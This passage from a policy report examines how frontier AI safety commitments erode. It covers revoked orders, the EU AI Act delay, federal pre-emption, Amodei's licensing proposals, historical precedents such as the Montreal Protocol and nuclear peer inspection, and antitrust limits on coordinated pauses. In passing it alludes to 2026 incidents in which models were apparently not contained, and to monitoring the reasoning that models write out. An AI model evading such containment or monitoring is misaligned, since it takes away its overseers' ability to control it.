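Governments also drop their commitments. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report to the government. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

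Trump's supporters said that Biden's order burdened companies with unnecessary requirements and threatened America's lead in AI. Some also objected that Biden had stretched a law about industrial production to regulate software without asking Congress. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so voters had notice of it and he had a mandate. But none of this was evidence that the models had become less dangerous. The order was easy to remove because it had never gone through Congress, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature.

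The European Union used its full legislative process to delay the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or control medical devices. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

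The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the Commission wanted to lower costs for European businesses. Enforcing a rule before anyone knows how to comply with it can produce a lot of paperwork and little safety, so the delay may have reduced protection less than its length suggests. The same law also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The delay is nevertheless erosion in this report's sense, because hiring systems can still treat applicants unfairly while the standards are late. If standards are late again in 2027, the EU will have a precedent for another postponement.

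The postponement does not affect the duties of frontier developers described above, which had already started.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

American state laws are also vulnerable because Congress can override them. One clause of SB 53 provides that the act doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

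Supporters of pre-emption say that AI companies serve a national market and should not have to comply with as many as fifty sets of rules, a cost that small companies can least afford. They also argue that AI, as a matter of national security, is the federal government's responsibility, and that conflicting state laws could help China catch up. These are serious arguments for a single federal standard, but they are less convincing as a case for having no standard, which is roughly what the White House proposed on 20 March 2026. According to Gallagher, its recommendations would have overridden state laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level.

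*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would have frozen state laws for a shorter period and made some existing federal AI programmes permanent. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. They warned that technology companies would use such a provision to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

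The federal government can also stop a state law before it passes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator of his own party by more than two to one, so the bill evidently did not end his political career.

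The main federal bill is now the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. The ban would cover most of SB 53 and RAISE, and the audit requirement in Illinois. After the summer's break-ins, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

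Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Pre-emption under Trahan's version would strengthen protection in most states, whereas the freeze proposed in June would have weakened it in California.

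The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, so with full attendance they would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. A strong federal law therefore needs either Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

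### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law, which differ from SB 53 most importantly in who makes the decisions.

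Under the plan, developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would then test the model. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Each developer would also have to let evaluators work inside the company.

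The other two principles concern speed. Developers could not use a new model that advances the frontier to develop more capable successors for 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The government could also block a model if its abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay.

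These rules would close the gap in SB 53, because a company could not escape them by editing its own framework. They would also cover training and internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began. A law would restrain all American developers at the same time, so Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would not apply.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. METR saw roughly one new internal model every six weeks at Anthropic. At that pace, a 60-day wait would always keep the latest one or two models out of this research, and a 90-day wait would keep out the latest two or three. Either wait would burden a company much more than Anthropic's present rule does.

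Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also says that companies that obey the law should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions make it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to replace strict rules with lenient ones.

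### The objections

Some critics think the plan favours Anthropic. Hot Air, a conservative website, argues that many of the possible evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and the movement it came from. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will end up writing the rules and shutting others out. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express commentary on Amodei's September essay, connects this to Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

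The worry about evaluators is the stronger of the two, though the law could address it by letting the government choose and pay them. Whether the rules would shut out small companies depends on where the threshold is. If they applied only to frontier training, they would exempt start-ups that build products on other companies' models. They would still cover a new company that wanted to train frontier models, but it would already need billions of dollars for computing. The wait would also hurt most the developer that uses AI most heavily in its own research, which may well be Anthropic. Anthropic could still benefit if the wait slowed a rival that was about to overtake it.

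Le Pogam also asks who would oversee the regulator, since Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could block it. An agency with that power could be too lenient, or could favour some companies for political reasons. Requiring it to publish reasons for each decision and allowing appeals to a court would help against both. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that the audits would constrain companies much, and he doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points to Anthropic's separate compliance framework as evidence that even a willing company may write one document for the law and another for itself.

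Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei proposes slowing China down too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models, but nobody knows how much shorter.

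The New Indian Express doubts that export controls solve the problem. It describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the trailing country speeds up to catch it. This outcome ends when the trailing country comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not when its supply of chips is restricted. An agreement to wait would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside American companies could enforce a wait in the United States, but China would have to accept similar inspections before either country could trust the other to wait.

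Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban would leave a regulator less discretion about speed and safeguards than Amodei's rules would, but officials would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built it. The same problem with foreign rivals would also be worse under a ban.

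## Institutional designs that have kept commitments in force

Some older commitments have lasted for decades, or become stricter, even as industries grew up around what they restricted. Studying only these successes can mislead, as can studying only failures, because commitments that failed may have had the same features as those that survived. It is more informative to study commitments that held only in part, and to compare the parts that held with those that failed.

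### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the usual chemicals for cooling refrigerators and propelling sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed a treaty in Montreal to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the century.

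The Montreal Protocol is remembered as a success because its members later strengthened it. Halving CFC use, as they had first agreed to do, would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs almost completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

The Montreal Protocol makes its limits easy to tighten. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The members can then change the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can approve the change by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer countries. The change binds every member after six months without new ratification, which is required only for adding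 a chemical. This procedure protects against drift, in which an unchanged rule becomes inadequate as the danger grows.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed competition from countries outside the treaty. Members could not trade CFCs with them, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. India and China at first refused to join. In 1990 the richer countries created a fund to pay poorer members' additional costs of complying, and within two years both India and China had joined.

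The Montreal Protocol may have lasted because CFCs were cheap to give up, rather than because of its design. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had already cut their emissions by more than the treaty required when it was only just taking effect.

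This accounts for much of the early progress, but in 1987 many uses of CFCs had no ready substitute. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that the technology panel helped create these substitutes. It brought together engineers from industries that used CFCs, who shared solutions and reported that larger cuts were feasible. Governments then set earlier deadlines, which gave companies a reason to keep looking. On this account, the treaty itself helped make compliance cheap.

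The same treaty also covered methyl bromide, a fumigant that strawberry and tomato growers relied on. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but growers lacked a good substitute, and the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its earlier use. The exemptions expired unless renewed, and growers had to justify them to an expert panel each time. By 2016 they had shrunk to almost nothing. The cost of substitutes affected how fast countries complied, but the expiry dates kept the exemptions from becoming permanent.

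Outsiders could check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Commitments about AI training can't be checked by this kind of remote measurement.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

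American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

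The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team that includes engineers on loan from other companies to each nuclear plant roughly every two years, and rates the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but according to Rees, INPO's president showed them once a year to a meeting of the chief executives, company by company. A poor rating embarrassed an executive in front of the people who would share the damage from an accident. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

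Embarrassment alone did not always make a company change. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president left early in 1988. INPO's inspectors had found the problem, but the company did not change its management until the regulator used its power to close the plant.

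Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this decline INPO caused. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so researchers cannot compare members with nonmembers, as they could for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. The NRC was also tightening its rules, and reactors earn more when they run without interruption. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and may have improved, at plants whose owners gained stronger financial reasons to keep them running.

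INPO may also be hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology, whereas the electricity companies that founded INPO were mostly regional monopolies with little reason to keep secrets from one another. AI developers are closer to the oil companies, although an accident at one developer could damage the reputation of them all.

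### Britain's 14-day limit

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. A faint line called the primitive streak appears at about that point, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. The nervous system has not yet begun to form by then. The committee admitted that biology offered no single obvious boundary, but thought the public needed a precise one.

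The UK Parliament put the 14-day limit on keeping human embryos for research into law in 1990. No licence can allow a scientist to keep an embryo longer, and anyone who does so risks up to ten years in prison. Many members of Parliament had wanted to ban the research altogether, so the limit was part of a bargain that also protected scientists. If scientists had tried to extend the limit, they might have lost permission to do the research at all.

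For 25 years the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab had little effect on researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Some people have since pressed for a longer limit, saying researchers could learn a great deal about miscarriage and birth defects by studying the third and fourth weeks.

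Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab had different results in different institutions. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, removed growth past 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments and recommended that reviewers consider proposals case by case. Britain's regulator proposed a 28-day limit in November 2024, but it could only recommend the change to Parliament, which had not changed the law by the end of that year. The science was the same in both cases, but only the society could change the rule itself. This is one comparison, and a legislature can also be slow for reasons unrelated to caution.

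Parliament loosened the rules around the limit without changing the limit itself. It approved more purposes for research in 2001 and allowed some human–animal hybrid embryos in 2008. Scientists can now use stem cells to build structures that closely resemble embryos. The law sets no time limit on these structures, so the rule could lose much of its importance without being amended.

Whether an extension would count as erosion is debatable. The case for extending rests mainly on new benefits, and nobody has shown that the original moral concern was mistaken. Under a strict test of new evidence, an extension would be erosion even if a large majority of the public came to support it.

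### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics thought promotion weakened regulation, especially after hearings in the early 1970s revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems it had approved. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

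Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 removed the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but the regulatory staff brought their old rules and habits to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the accident at Three Mile Island four years later, a presidential commission found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing new plants and sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

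In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered ordering the plant to shut down earlier for inspection, but agreed to let it run several weeks longer. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had been trying to limit the owner's losses. Visits by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations hadn't caught the corrosion either.

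A separate regulator still answers to politicians. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications within fixed deadlines. These changes may correct real delays, but they bring back some of the old duty to promote nuclear energy. Similarly, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties in 1996, but the 737 MAX crashes still happened more than twenty years later.

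### Four designs proposed for AI

Each of the following designs addresses a different cause of erosion, and none has had a full test on frontier developers.

| Design | Cause of erosion it addresses | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that binds once enough rivals join | Fear of losing to a less careful rival | The Montreal Protocol, but its members were states |
| A shared limit on capability | Thresholds that each company sets and can move | Britain's 14-day limit, which is far easier to measure |
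| Change logs and notice periods | Quiet or last-minute rewriting | The revisions of the recombinant DNA guidelines, which a public agency controlled |
| Penalties that grow with revenue | Profits that outgrow a fixed fine | European competition law; fines under the EU's AI Act are too new to judge |

### Promises that wait for rivals

An assurance contract binds each signatory only once enough others have signed, so nobody is bound alone. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

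In an informal offer quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic says it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, though its own offer doesn't yet specify these.

A contract's chance of taking effect depends heavily on how many signatures it requires. Suppose there are six developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of signing. If the contract needs all six, it has a 26 percent chance of taking effect. If it needs only five, the chance is 66 percent, but the sixth developer may then carry on alone. According to InfoCom, Dario Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. The Montreal Protocol dealt with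 this problem by restricting trade with countries that had not joined, but AI developers have no comparable way to penalise a company that refuses to join.

Signatories also need to know whether the others are complying. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which found competitor clauses in some form at six companies, explains why this is hard. A company may keep its safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders who test its model can't see all of them. A company that misjudges a rival could lower its own protection by mistake. Even if it judges the rival correctly, lowering its protection may not be justified, because some harms grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model. Embedded evaluators could give all signatories some of the missing information.

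Williams and colleagues note that in September 2025 Google DeepMind dropped the competitor clause that had covered its whole framework, though it kept a narrower one for security measures. Such clauses let a company follow a careless competitor. Williams and colleagues also describe a principle from European transport regulation under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. A similar rule for AI would make companies match their most careful competitor.

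### The antitrust obstacle

American law may forbid the kind of agreement that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause by several developers. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that the others will pause. If the companies sign a contract with each other, they risk the strictest treatment under competition law. A middle option is for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, which is easier to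 defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back the others. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause credible, but they also help to prove that competitors made an agreement.

Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic risks differently, but a company could find out only through years of litigation, and could owe triple damages if it lost. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that existing legal protections for joint research cover such agreements only in part. The firm thinks a court would view more favourably a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. That would be safer legally, but companies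 would lose the joint delay that makes an assurance contract useful.

Developers that coordinate to slow AI down face a real legal risk. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that nine days after Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused four developers of such coordination, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The accusation doesn't show that an agreement existed.

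Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in a draft of the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Both the regulations and the exemption could protect large companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules while protected by an antitrust exemption.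 Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for an exemption to talk with rivals about safety.

Antitrust law probably allows AI companies to share safety information. Regulators said in 2014 that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that safety information could follow the same model. But it points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a joint pause requires.

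A broad antitrust exemption would be risky because companies that agree to release models more slowly can also keep charging for old ones. A narrower exemption could require a public agency to approve the conditions for starting and ending a pause, forbid any discussion of prices, and expire after a set time, like the exemptions for methyl bromide. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders every developer to stop at a specified threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law seems unlikely in the near future.

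### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his proposals for a law, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each agreed limit. The limits could change as safety techniques improved. A shared limit would prevent a company from moving its own threshold and keep careful companies from falling behind competitors.

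OpenAI proposes to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and predict each one from those before it. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave token i a probability of pᵢ, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the scores are based on natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and GPT-4's to choosing among 2.5. OpenAI saw powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says the company doesn't know what they will be and may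 not be testing for them.

The best argument for limiting general ability, as measured by perplexity, is that the limit also covers dangers nobody foresaw, which a test for biological weapons cannot do. Perplexity also depends on the base model, the product of the first stage of training, so a company could measure it before the later stages.

However, the measure misses improvements made after that first stage, which is a serious gap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also give developers good reason to shift their effort to the stages it doesn't count.

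The scores are also hard to compare. Companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Mowshowitz adds that they divide text into tokens differently. Measuring the error per character would partly correct for this, but companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Pachocki also notes that text is never perfectly predictable and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability, so setting the limit wrong by a hundredth could matter a great deal.

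InfoCom reports that nobody outside OpenAI can currently check its figures, because they come from its internal code. An independent laboratory with a secret test text could fix this if every developer gave it access. Some outside experts still welcome the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around, and Mowshowitz wants other developers to publish their scores. He notes that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but has not named an alternative measure.

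OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It suggests that developers pass the first limit only when they can monitor models well enough, for example with a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out. It doesn't say who would judge whether the monitoring is good enough. If the developers did, they would face the same temptation as a company assessing its own model, and a joint decision could be worse because no competitor would have a reason to object. The Montreal Protocol gave the assessment to expert panels and the decision to governments.

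In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capabilities and an international authority that could inspect developers and require audits. But the new proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Companies that agreed on limits by themselves would also run into antitrust law.

### Notice before a promise changes

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks and concluded that, without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. A log should show the old and new wording of every change, the reason for it and the models it affects. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to keep such a log for officials, but the public has no right to see it.

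A notice period would go further by keeping the old promise in force after the company announces a weaker one. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company had to meet it. With 90 days' notice, the original standard would have applied until 12 August. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped on 24 February 2026 would have lasted until 25 May, and any model that crossed a threshold before then would still have triggered it. California's law instead lets a company change its framework first and publish the change up to 30 days later.

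Companies should be free to tighten a promise at once, and a real emergency might justify a faster change if an outside body agreed. The main drawback is that a company would have to follow a mistaken rule for three more months. Companies might also promise less in the first place.

The revisions of the recombinant DNA guidelines are the nearest precedent for requiring notice and comment before a safety commitment changes, because critics could point out weaknesses in the evidence before the rules changed. But a public agency made the final decision on those revisions. No study has tested whether notice restrains a company that can ignore the comments, and experience with treaties suggests that a determined party waits until the notice period ends. In 2019, the United States gave the required six months' notice and then left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

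### Penalties that grow with revenue

A fixed fine deters a company less as its revenue grows. The EU's AI Act avoids this by capping fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, but that is only 11 days of revenue. If a company earned all its revenue from the model in question and regulators caught every breach, the largest fine would make it worth waiting up to 11 days for a safeguard. If they caught half, it would be worth waiting five or six days. At that detection rate, deterring the company from skipping an eight-week delay would take a fine of about 31 percent of annual revenue, unless the damage to its reputation also deterred it.

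Fines that large could ruin a company over an honest mistake, and courts might refuse to impose them. A more precise design would base the fine on what the company earned from the model while in breach. A regulator that caught half of all breaches would then charge twice that amount, which would cancel the expected gain for a company of any size. Those earnings could be difficult to calculate if the company sells several models together or uses the new one only for its own research.

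High maximum fines also achieve little if officials don't use them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its revenue for misleading a merger review, but it fined Facebook €110 million over WhatsApp, less than half the maximum. INPO's members face a smaller penalty that is harder to avoid, since a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium without a court case or a political decision. An insurer could do something similar for AI developers, but it would need inspectors it trusted and enough experience of accidents to set premiums.
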